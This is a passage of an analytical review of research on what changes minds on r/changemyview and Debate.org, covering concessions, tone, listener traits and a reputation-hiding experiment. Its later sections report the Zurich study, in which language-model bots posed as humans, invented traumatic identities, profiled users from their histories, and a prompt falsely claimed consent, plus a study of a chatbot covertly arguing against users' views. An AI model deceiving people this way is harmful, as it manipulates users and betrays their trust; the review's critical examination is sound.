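Musi and colleagues suggest that concessions have become routine on a forum devoted to understanding other people's views, so posters hardly notice them. Readers elsewhere may respond differently. In a collection of comments on Yahoo News articles, software detected concessions in 49% of those that expert annotators had labelled persuasive and 33% of the others. But the software was not very accurate, and the "persuasive" label could mean merely that the writer was trying to persuade.

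### Conceding to someone who is already yielding

Freeborn and colleagues used the same 2016 corpus as Musi and colleagues, but only Freeborn's group found that concessions were associated with success. The results differ partly because Freeborn's group used a broader category, which also includes offering compromises and finding common ground. Another likely reason is that Musi's group compared lines of argument in the same thread, and therefore with the same poster, while Freeborn's group compared discussions with different posters.

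When a poster writes "I hadn't thought of that", a challenger can easily concede a point in return, while a poster who rejects every point is more likely to get another objection. Challengers' concessions would then be common in successful exchanges even if they had no effect. In the invented example below, half of 200 posters are already yielding and the rest are firm. Whatever the challenger does, a yielding poster has a 60% chance of giving a delta and a firm one has a 10% chance.

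| Posters | Deltas when the challenger concedes | Deltas when the challenger does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who are yielding | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 100 who are firm | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 | 38 of 80 (48%) | 32 of 120 (27%) |

Conceding makes no difference within either group, yet the bottom row gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, close to the 2.4 implied by Freeborn and colleagues' coefficient. The same process could make direct challenges look harmful, because challengers would use them mostly against posters who weren't going to change their minds.

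The language model's forecasts were too weak to correct for this by separating posters who were about to yield from those who would hold firm. Even after adjustment, they were slightly less accurate than the researchers' simple reference forecast.

Freeborn and colleagues also don't say whether all the replies they labelled came from challengers. If some came from posters, the model may have labelled a remark such as "fair point, I was wrong about that" as a concession, and such a remark would predict a delta simply because the poster was reporting a change of mind.

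A better test would use only root replies, which challengers write before the poster has answered them. A concession in a root reply cannot be a response to how the poster behaved in that exchange, although it might still reflect a post that sounded uncertain from the start. Advice to challengers would need stronger evidence, such as an experiment that randomly adds a concession to otherwise identical replies.

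### Estimating the effect of tone

Without an experiment, researchers can try to limit their comparisons to exchanges that were alike before the reply. Sridhar and Getoor (2019) did this in *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates*, using arguments about abortion, gay marriage, evolution and gun control from another site, 4Forums.com. In each exchange, one person posted, a second replied and the first wrote again. Crowd workers had rated the replies on scales such as nasty to nice and emotional to factual.

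A simple comparison of nice and nasty replies would mislead, because an angry opening post may provoke a nasty reply and also lead to an angry second post. Sridhar and Getoor wanted to estimate the average effect of tone with such influences removed:

*ψ* = E<sub>*Z*</sub>[ E(*Y* | *T* = 1, *Z*) − E(*Y* | *T* = 0, *Z*) ]

*T* is 1 for a nice reply and 0 for a nasty one, *Y* is the outcome, *Z* is everything that affects both *T* and *Y*, and E means an average. The formula takes the difference in average outcome between nice and nasty replies among exchanges with the same *Z*, then averages those differences over all exchanges. In the invented example about concessions, *T* is whether the challenger concedes and *Z* is whether the poster is already yielding. The difference is zero whether or not the poster is already yielding, so *ψ* is correctly zero.

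For *Z*, Sridhar and Getoor used the debate topic, the emotional words in the first post and an estimate of both writers' ideologies. They inferred ideology from clusters of words that tend to occur together. In the debates on evolution, for instance, one cluster included "mutation" and "gene" and another "Bible" and "creation".

The study measured how much the writing changed between the first person's two posts, using the frequency of certain types of words. A negative number in the table means the writing changed less after the tone named first. Standard errors are in brackets.

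| Tones compared | What changed | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice and nasty | Negative emotion | −0.8 | −0.3 (0.2) |
| Nice and nasty | Linguistic style | −0.6 | −0.3 (0.4) |
| Factual and emotional | Negative emotion | −0.8 | −0.3 (0.1) |
| Factual and emotional | Linguistic style | −2.3 | −1.2 (0.3) |
| Asserting and questioning | Linguistic style | −1.7 | −1.2 (0.3) |

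Adjustment removed more than half of the difference in negative emotion between nice and nasty replies, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The effects of factual and asserting replies on style shrank but did not disappear. If tone on r/changemyview is confounded to a similar degree, the raw associations between friendly replies and deltas could be much larger than the effect of friendliness itself.

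The method can correct only for what *Z* contains. Two people may use the same words about gun control even though one is much more willing to change their mind, and this openness is probably the most important thing to hold constant in a study of deltas. The adjustment could also overcorrect, because Sridhar and Getoor drew part of *Z* from the reply itself, where tone and subject matter are hard to separate.

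The outcome also does not measure persuasion, because someone whose style hardly changes after a factual reply may be calmly reconsidering their view or repeating it.

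## Whose views change

A reply that persuades one poster may not persuade another, so some of an argument's apparent strength may depend on the reader. Most busy threads in the 2016 corpus ended without a delta. Tan and colleagues asked whether a challenger could have predicted this from the original post alone.

### Signs of an open view

They used only posts that drew at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster, so that a view would not look resistant just because few people had contested it. This gave them 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 held-out posts. They left out any post containing the word "changed", in case the poster had gone back to announce the outcome.

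In a pilot study, annotators who had to pick the more open of two posts were right half the time, no better than guessing. The best model reached an AUC of only about 0.54, which means it ranked the open post above the resistant one in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Simple accuracy would have been misleading, because a model that called every view resistant would have been right about 70% of the time.

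The differences between open and resistant views were therefore slight, but some were statistically reliable or carried large weights in the models:

| | Views that changed | Views that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "I", "me" | "we", "us" |
| Typical words | "help", "please" | "anyone", "certain", "ever", "nothing", "wrong" |
| Adjectives | Comparatives, such as "better" | Superlatives, such as "best" |
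| Tone | Calmer and happier, with more words that suggest control | More excited |
| Layout | More paragraphs, bold type and bullet lists | Less structure |
| Topics | Food; books | Government and countries; sex and weight |

Two of the resistant words, "anyone" and "nothing", are among those that Chen and colleagues linked to success when a challenger uses them.

Tan and colleagues relate the pronouns to self-affirmation. In psychological experiments, people who have just affirmed something they value about themselves judge evidence against their beliefs less defensively. On this explanation, posters who write "I" affirm themselves by treating the view as their own, while those who write "we" spread responsibility for it across a group.

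Those experiments are only loosely related to pronoun use. Participants typically affirm something unrelated to the disputed belief, so that less of their self-respect depends on being right about it. Posters who write "I believe" tie the belief more closely to themselves, which could just as easily make it harder to give up. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who used "I" more often scored lower on openness.

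The pronouns may reflect what a post is about and why its author wrote it. Someone who writes "I can't enjoy poetry, please help" wants to solve a personal difficulty, and one good suggestion might be enough. "We should leave NATO" is a claim about government, one of the topics on which people are least likely to change their minds. The words "help" and "please" fit this explanation better than they fit self-affirmation. Topic can't be the whole explanation, since adding it did not improve the predictions. But no one seems to have checked whether "I" is still associated with open views among posts on the same subject, and Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features causes openness.

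The structure of a post is also open to more than one interpretation. Tan and colleagues suggest that a carefully laid-out post shows engagement, but such a post may just contain more separate claims to concede.

Posters may differ in how open they are even if the AUC is low. Everyone in the sample had volunteered to be challenged, which probably excluded the most stubborn people. The outcome also depends on who happens to reply, which cannot be known from the post.

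### What posters wrote elsewhere

A poster's Reddit history predicts whether they will change their mind better than the post itself does. In *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020) used word-counting software to estimate each poster's personality traits from the first 1,000 words they had written anywhere on Reddit. When these traits alone were used to predict whether the poster would give a delta, the AUC was 0.64 in the 2016 corpus and 0.62 in a larger collection, compared with 0.56 and 0.52 when the words of the post were used instead.

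The correlations between resistance and the "Big Five" traits, psychologists' standard dimensions of personality, were all tiny. The largest, for agreeableness, was 0.075, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation. For openness, it was 0.019. Al-Khatib and colleagues infer that only a complex combination of traits predicts resistance.

Another possibility is that the model learned to recognise frequent posters who often gave deltas, or never did. A poster's trait scores are the same for every post they write, and the researchers do not mention keeping each person's posts together when they split the data. If so, the model's predictions would still draw on information about the listener, but they would not be evidence about personality.

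Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, did keep posters separate. Their system predicts whether a particular comment will persuade a particular poster, in four steps:

1. A language model reads the post and writes a question about its author, such as whether they put individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare.
2. Search software finds the author's earlier posts and comments that bear on the question.
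3. A second model summarises these as a profile.
4. A third model reads the post, the comment and the profile, and predicts whether the comment will win a delta.

The profile raised the AUC from 0.568 to 0.616 with a small Llama model and from 0.654 to 0.683 with a larger one. The AUC fell from 0.642 to 0.630 with GPT-4o mini. For all three models, profiles that listed only demographic facts did worse than the full profiles.

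Park and colleagues found no kind of trait that improved predictions on every post. With the small Llama model, for example, more detail about how posters reason was associated with better predictions on posts that made political judgments, but worse predictions on posts that made social and moral ones. They conclude that which of a listener's traits matter depends on the subject.

However, the pattern also depended on which model made the prediction. When the researchers ranked each poster's past comments by how much they helped a model predict, any two models shared on average only about 1.25 of their top five comments, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated. If those comments revealed what persuades a person, the models should have agreed more often. Some of the gain may come from text that happens to suit a particular model.

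### Voters who already hold beliefs

Many onlookers who voted before and after debates on Debate.org also listed their ideology and their stance on dozens of controversial issues, so researchers could compare their beliefs with the debaters'. The studies below predict which side won a voter over, not whether a voter would change their mind at all.

Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates. In one test, they studied debates between people of different ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian, and included only voters who shared one debater's ideology and had changed their stance. In another, they included voters whether or not they had changed their stance, and predicted which side a liberal or conservative voter would give more points.

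Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, then separated voters who started undecided (4,360 votes) from those who switched sides (2,642 votes). In the table, "baseline" is the accuracy of always guessing the side that won more often, and the last column shows how much accuracy rises when listener traits are added to language.

| Voters | Baseline | Listener traits | Language | Both | Added by traits |
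|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed stance, religious debates (Durmus and Cardie) | 56.10% | 65.37% | 65.37% | 66.42% | 1.05 points |
| Changed stance, all topics (Durmus and Cardie) | 57.31% | 62.97% | 61.01% | 65.74% | 4.73 points |
| Undecided beforehand (Longpré and colleagues) | 57.43% | 61.47% | 66.95% | 69.01% | 2.06 points |
| Switched sides (Longpré and colleagues) | 59.42% | 61.54% | 66.65% | 67.22% | 0.57 points |
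| Awarding points, political debates (Durmus and Cardie) | 50.91% | 80.40% | 59.60% | 81.81% | 22.21 points |

The striking result in the bottom row mostly reflects loyalty, because it includes voters who had agreed with one side all along and may have rewarded that side whatever it argued. Among people who changed their minds, listener traits add between about half a point and five points. Even the gain in the first row is doubtful, because Durmus and Cardie report the best of several combinations. When they combined the ideology match with their full best set of language features, accuracy was 64.37%, lower than with either alone.

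Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language, while Longpré and colleagues found the reverse. Longpré and colleagues suspect that the topics explain the difference, because the earlier study concentrated on politics and religion, the subjects of most of the listed issues. That can't be the full explanation, since the earlier study also covered all topics. Across all topics, listener traits did about equally well in both studies (63% and about 61.5%), but the language results differed. The earlier study's best language-only model used just the length of each side's text and reached 61%, whereas the later study's full set of language features reached almost 67%. The apparent importance of listeners therefore depends partly on how well a model captures the arguments' language.

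The votes themselves are more direct evidence that listeners disagree. A model that uses only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so if three voters favour one side and one favours the other, it can be right about three at most. This capped accuracy at 75.35% in the political debates, meaning about a quarter of the votes went against the majority in their own debate. The cap was 92.86% for voters who changed their stance in religious debates, but many of those debates probably had only one such voter, which left no room for disagreement.

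Longpré and colleagues also found that different language features mattered to the two groups. Leaving out citations and references to the opponent slightly improved predictions for undecided voters, from 66.95% to 67.20%, but worsened them for voters who switched sides, from 66.65% to 66.12%. Leaving out words that express opinion or feeling had the opposite effects. Longpré and colleagues suggest that undecided voters respond to content, while decided voters respond to how the debater comes across. With a few thousand votes, differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

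### Personality and kinds of argument

In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) gave 637 online workers a ten-question personality test and asked their views on issues such as the death penalty. The workers then read a balanced summary of both sides, a factual exchange from an online forum or an emotional one, and rated their views again on a slider. The table shows how far views moved on average across 5,185 responses.

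| What people read | Started near neutral | Started at an extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Factual exchange | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.51 | 0.43 |

People with extreme views moved less on average, as expected, but the amount they moved varied more, so some must have moved a long way. The summaries argued both sides, so the figures presumably count movement in either direction. Some of the measured movement could come from imprecision in setting the slider twice, and the study reports no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything.

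Lukin and colleagues then predicted whether each person would move far towards one side, far towards the other, or not much. Adding all five personality traits raised the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. Personality therefore seems to matter most when an argument appeals to emotion.

Lukin and colleagues go further and say that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. Their evidence is that each of these traits improved the predictions. But a trait would improve them just as much if people who scored high on it were less convinced by emotional arguments, so the result doesn't show the direction of the effect.

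### Why an argument has no single strength

If listeners differ in these ways, "how persuasive is this argument?" has no answer until someone specifies the audience. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, express this with a model that researchers also use for exams and for votes in legislatures. The probability that argument *j* persuades listener *i* is

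*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*α<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>j</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

Here *α* is the listener's position on some scale, such as left to right, and *β* is how hard the argument is for anyone to accept. The third quantity, *φ*, is the argument's polarity, or how far its appeal depends on who is listening. With invented values, three arguments can look almost equally strong on average:

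| Argument | *φ* | *β* | Listener with *α* = 1 | Listener with *α* = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| C | −2 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 26% |

The averages alone would give a challenger no reason to prefer any of them, but a challenger who knew the listener would choose B for the first listener and C for the second.

Kornilova and colleagues can estimate *α* for individuals only if each listener responds to several arguments and each argument reaches several listeners. On r/changemyview a poster sees many replies, but each reply is written for one poster. The archive therefore can't show whether a reply that failed to persuade was weak or would have persuaded someone else.

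Comparing matched pairs of replies to the same poster doesn't solve this problem, because the odds ratio still averages over posters. Suppose replies with a personal story win two-thirds of their pairs with half of all posters and one-third with the other half. Overall they win half, the odds ratio is 1, and a study would report that stories make no difference. The even split of concessions between winning and losing lines of argument could hide a pattern like this. Positive results are ambiguous too. The odds ratio of 1.16 for links might reflect a slight benefit with every poster or a large one with the few who open them.

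An average can mislead in the same way when the listener is a judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Debate improved on single advice by 15.17% among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, but by only 4.73% among sceptics. This may be because the mainstream group had more room to improve. With a single adviser, it appeared to do worse than the sceptics (odds ratio 0.70), although that difference was not statistically significant.

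## Experiments on the forum: hidden reputations and AI-written replies

Matched pairs cannot establish what causes a delta, because the two challengers may differ in skill, timing or reputation. A regression can adjust only for measured differences.

For example, challengers with high delta counts win more often, which could mean that posters defer to the count or only that skilled people accumulate deltas. Forum members had suggested years earlier that the count might sway posters, but the policy didn't change, which Manzoor and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of telling the two explanations apart. An experiment can separate them by randomly choosing whose count is visible. Challengers with visible and hidden counts should then be similar on average, both in skill and in ways that nobody measured.

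### Hiding the delta count

Manzoor and colleagues ran this experiment from 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021, with the moderators' consent. It covered 19,965 challengers who had already earned at least one delta. The researchers sorted them into seven bands, from 1–9 deltas to 100 or more, and hid the delta counts of a randomly chosen half of each band. Almost 95% of the challengers had fewer than ten deltas, so without the bands, chance could easily have split the few with very high counts unevenly.

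A challenger whose delta count was hidden looked the same as someone who had never won a delta. The forum's software restores the count whenever the challenger wins another delta, so the researchers ran a program every minute to remove it again.

The outcome was each challenger's persuasion rate, meaning the share of the posts they challenged during the experiment whose poster gave them a delta. If *Y*<sup>1</sup> is a challenger's rate with the count hidden and *Y*<sup>0</sup> is the same person's rate with it visible, the effect of hiding status is

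*τ* = E[*Y*<sup>1</sup> − *Y*<sup>0</sup>].

Nobody can observe both rates for one person at the same time, but random assignment lets researchers use the average of one half to estimate what the other half's average would have been under the same condition.

Across all challengers, hiding status changed the persuasion rate by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1, so there was no detectable average effect. But the bands moved in different directions, and Manzoor and colleagues combined them into three groups:

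| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Change when hidden | *p* | Rate with count visible | Rate with count hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 (low) | 18,892 | −0.1 points | 0.559 | – | – |
| 10–39 (moderate) | 844 | +1.2 points | 0.010 | about 1.4% | about 2.6% |
| 40 or more (high) | 229 | −2.3 points | 0.043 | about 5.6% | about 3.3% |

The last two columns follow from the relative changes the researchers report. The gain of 1.2 points was an 84% increase, so the moderate group's rate with visible counts must have been 1.2/0.84, or about 1.4%. The loss of 2.3 points was a 41% decrease, so the high group's rate with visible counts must have been 2.3/0.41, or about 5.6%.

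These rates are averages over challengers, so someone who challenged one post counts as much as someone who challenged a hundred. Dividing each group's successful challenges by all its challenges gives nearly equal rates of 5.8% for the low and moderate groups and 6.5% for the high group. The fourfold gap between the high and moderate groups in the table therefore doesn't mean that a challenge from a high-status user was four times as likely to succeed. In the moderate group, the busiest challengers must have done much better than the occasional ones. If the averages also include people who challenged nothing during those ten weeks, with a rate of zero, part of the effect could reflect participation, since challengers who lost a hard-won count might have stopped replying.

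Even so, the result for the high-status group is the best evidence that the count itself makes challengers more persuasive. Taken at face value, it means that about two-fifths of the average high-status challenger's success comes from the count.

### How firm the result is

The harm from a moderate count is surprising because hiding the count made these challengers look as if they had never changed anyone's mind, yet they did better. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that posters don't notice counts below ten, notice counts in the teens but view them unfavourably, and are impressed by counts above a hundred. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and no one asked the posters how they viewed the counts.

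These results could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers fixed the seven bands in advance but drew the boundaries of the three groups after seeing which bands had gone up and which had gone down. This puts bands that rose by luck together with others that rose, which makes the *p*-values too small. Tested separately, only the bands of 10–19 deltas (*p* = 0.036) and 100 or more (*p* = 0.019) showed significant effects. Neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, which requires a *p*-value below about 0.007. The high group is also small, and the 95% interval for its loss runs from almost nothing to about 4.7 points.

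The analysis also assumes that hiding one challenger's count doesn't affect anyone else, which may be false because challengers compete in the same threads. Suppose hiding a high-status challenger's count leads a poster to give a delta to a rival with a visible count instead. The first challenger loses a delta and the rival gains one, so the gap between the two halves of the experiment grows by two, but the total number of deltas stays the same. Hiding everyone's count might therefore have a smaller effect than hiding half of them. Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to later work.

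### Long-winded challengers

If posters use status as a shortcut, they should rely on it more when an argument is tiring to read. To test this, Manzoor and colleagues divided challengers into quarters by the average length of their replies. Among challengers with 100 or more deltas, hiding the count lowered the success rate of the quarter with the longest replies by 6.45 percentage points more than that of the quarter with the shortest (*p* = 0.018). Among those with 10–19 deltas, the effect of hiding the count did not vary significantly with reply length.

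This fits heuristic processing, but only 72 challengers had 100 or more deltas, so each quarter has perhaps 18 of them, about nine with a hidden count. The researchers also did not randomise length, and people who write long replies may choose different topics or attract different posters. Manzoor and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

They also used a language model, trained on cases where a poster quoted a passage and then rebutted it, to estimate how many of a challenger's points each answer disputed. When the count was visible, posters disputed more of the points made by challengers with fewer than 40 deltas. They disputed fewer of the points made by high-status challengers, but that difference was not statistically significant. Manzoor and colleagues interpret the extra criticism as a sign of mistrust, which might explain why moderate-status challengers did worse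 when their counts were visible. But low-status challengers also attracted extra criticism, and their persuasion rate did not change.

### An estimate without an experiment

Manzoor and three other researchers had already estimated the effect of reputation in *Influence via Ethos*, using seven years of records from the forum. They used an instrumental variable, which is something close to an accident that raised some people's reputations and not others'. This instrument must change reputation, and it must affect present success only through reputation.

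Their instrument is a measure of the competition that each challenger faced in past debates. The reasoning is probably that someone whose earlier threads were crowded had less chance of winning deltas than an equally good challenger who met few rivals. The two would now differ in reputation but not in skill. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

effect of one point = (difference in present persuasion rate) / (difference in reputation),

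where both differences compare people who had crowded threads in the past with people who had quiet ones. To take invented numbers, if the first group has 5 fewer points on average and now persuades 0.5 percentage points less often, each point is worth 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers also used neural language models to adjust for the text of the arguments. They conclude that 10 more reputation points increase the probability of success by 31% of the platform's average, which would raise a 3% rate to about 3.9%.

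The estimate depends on the assumption that past competition affects present persuasion only through reputation. That assumption would fail if people who enjoy crowded controversies keep returning to them and posters in those threads are harder to persuade, because past competition would then predict present failure regardless of reputation. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) faces the same problem in finding an instrument on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. People there gain reputation by answering often and by answering popular questions, which more voters see. Frequent answering would be a poor instrument if practice also improved people's answers.

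Both studies found that a high reputation helps, but their results differ for moderate ones. If the earlier study's estimated gain of 31% for every 10 points were constant, a count of 15 would raise a challenger's success by almost half. In the experiment, showing a moderate count cut success by almost half, from about 2.6% to 1.4%. The earlier estimate doesn't refute this result, because a single average for the whole platform can't show such a reversal. The experiment is better evidence on whether the visible number matters because it needs no assumption about past competition, but its result for moderate counts needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

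### AI-written replies on the live forum

The second intervention changed who wrote the replies. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted arguments by language models from accounts that appeared to belong to people. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the procedure:

1. A model screened out new posts that a reply could not answer without knowledge of events after 2023.
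2. The researchers assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing topics and reading difficulty across them.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. Another model judged the candidates against each other in a knockout tournament.
5. After one of the researchers had checked the winning reply, a semi-automated account posted it with a random delay of at least 10 minutes.

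The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers then dropped every post that its author had since deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | How the replies were different | Persuasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The models saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The models also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
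| Community aligned | The writer was a model with further training on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary root replies by forum members | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did about one percentage point better than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with a later finding by Park and colleagues that profiles containing only demographic facts predicted deltas less well than fuller profiles.

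### Comparing the bots with people

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another, but the experiment had no human condition. Forum members chose which posts to answer, and many of their root replies were probably hasty. The bots answered only posts that had passed a screening step, and a model selected each reply as the best of 16. A closer human equivalent would be a careful writer who drafted 16 replies and had an editor choose the best.

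The bots still did better after the researchers adjusted for how soon each reply appeared. The researchers also calculated individual persuasion rates for people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of a smaller group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. This second check excludes casual visitors, but the bots still had the advantage of 16 drafts.

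Dropping the deleted posts is a bigger concern, because it removed 55% of the sample. Posters who were unhappy with a discussion may have been more likely to delete it, which would make the rates in the table too high. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the published rates imply about 70 deltas. Even if the bots had earned no deltas on the deleted posts, 70 in 1,061 attempts would be 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%.

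Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a critique of the experiment, objects that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls among the users they argued with, or for the way the forum awards deltas. These problems would also affect human challengers, though not necessarily to the same extent. The experiment's bots very probably did better than the average root reply, but it is much less certain that they argued better than a person who put in the same effort.

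### Why training on winning comments may have backfired

The model with extra training on delta-winning comments earned deltas about half as often as the generic models. With equal-sized conditions, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so it is probably real but far from certain. The lower rate is also unexpected, because delta-winning comments are the most obvious examples of what persuades people on the forum.

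One possible explanation is that winning and losing replies have similar wording, so the winning comments contain few clues about why they won. A model that imitates them would then mainly learn how forum members write, including their typos, digressions and unsupported claims. Its success rate would move towards the human rate, which is consistent with the 9% result, between the rates for people and for the generic models.

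Deltas also go to comments late in an exchange. A short answer to a poster's last doubt may win a delta because of the comments before it, but it would be a poor example of an opening argument. If the training data included many such comments, it would have trained the model for the wrong task.

The conditions also differed in which models wrote the drafts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised drafts. One version of GPT-4o wrote all the community-aligned drafts, so the tournament probably had less variety to choose from. The experiment had no condition in which ordinary GPT-4o wrote all 16 drafts, so it can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the training.

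### What the bots wrote

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the bots' comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the poster or corrects them | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Agrees with the poster or concedes something | 72.6% |
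| Claims authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to a social group, such as an age group or a nationality | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Uses a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

The shares of comments containing agreement and disagreement add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments must have contained both. This combination resembles the argumentative concessions that Musi and colleagues studied.

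A language model has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied on events that never happened. The 46.1% is less informative because Jaidka and Ahmed's examples of this tactic, which they call identity targeting, include a comment that only mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists. Mentioning a group does little to tailor an argument to the poster.

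According to Jaidka and Ahmed, earlier studies found that most human counterarguments on the forum contained no claim to authority, and that agreement was about as common as disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the bots with people in the same threads. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, and the analysis doesn't relate the tactics to deltas, so it shows how the bots argued but not which tactics worked. Reputation is unlikely to explain the bots' success, because the publicly reported totals were between 6 and 12 deltas per account, and the status experiment found either no effect or a disadvantage in that range.

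In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) compared AI and human arguments without deceiving anyone. They gave three older models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, political and social posts from the 2016 corpus and told each model it had one chance to change the poster's view. Software then scored the replies for the social signals that Monti and colleagues studied.

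Nearly every AI reply expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", but trust was among the rarest signals in human comments that had won deltas. The AI replies were less likely than those comments to express knowledge or similarity (odds about 47% and 39% lower, respectively), the two signals most strongly associated with deltas when people write the replies. If these signals changed minds, AI replies should do badly, but the Zurich bots did well. The bots used newer models and may have expressed more knowledge, as their frequent references to outside sources suggest. Alternatively, the two signals may accompany successful human arguments without causing their success.

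Dönmez and Falenska also showed crowd workers 100 posts, each with a GPT-3.5 reply and a human comment that had won a delta from the poster. In 83 cases, the workers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. But the posters never saw the AI replies, so the workers were guessing what would persuade someone else. Guo and colleagues' military reservists had also been poor judges of which comments changed a poster's mind. The 83% is therefore better evidence of what onlookers find impressive than of how often posters would give a delta.

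### Deception and consent

The invented experiences were often intimate. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that spoke "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder reports on another account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

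The invented identities limit what the experiment can show about AI. A poster who believes a surrogate mother is replying can reasonably treat her experience as evidence. A human challenger willing to invent the same history might have won just as many deltas. The experiment measured the combined effect of AI writing and unlimited false testimony, and nobody knows how well the same models would have done without the false testimony.

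The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, once it was over. The CMV Mod Team (2025) informed the forum on 26 April in *META*. The moderators wrote that the rules prohibit undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They objected that the researchers had profiled people without their consent, and had switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

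The researchers said in their defence that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but considered the question important enough to justify breaking them.

The experiment was less intrusive than slipping arguments into unrelated conversations, because posters on the forum invite challenges. But the forum promises them human challengers, and their invitation does not cover fabricated trauma or a search through their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for that search falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

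The argument about feasibility is stronger for individual posters than for the moderators. A poster who knows a reply comes from a machine may respond differently, but the moderators could have agreed to the study without telling anyone. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview on research ethics, compares them with school administrators, whose permission researchers would seek before studying the pupils. The interviewee also thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study out of the low-risk category.

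Manzoor and colleagues did not ask individual users for consent either, but they had the moderators' agreement, and they removed a piece of true information instead of adding false information.

The experiment may also have harmed the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether members will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. The researchers report that no user voiced suspicion during the experiment, though Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

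The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. It also judged the risks minimal and the findings important, and said it had no legal power to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The results are therefore available only as an extended abstract, and others cannot check the analysis without the full paper.

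### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The posters in the Zurich experiment knew that someone was trying to change their mind, but they did not know that they were arguing with a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), by contrast, participants knew that they were talking to an AI system but not that it was trying to persuade them.

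The researchers recruited registered voters from three US states to use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. A second got a version instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

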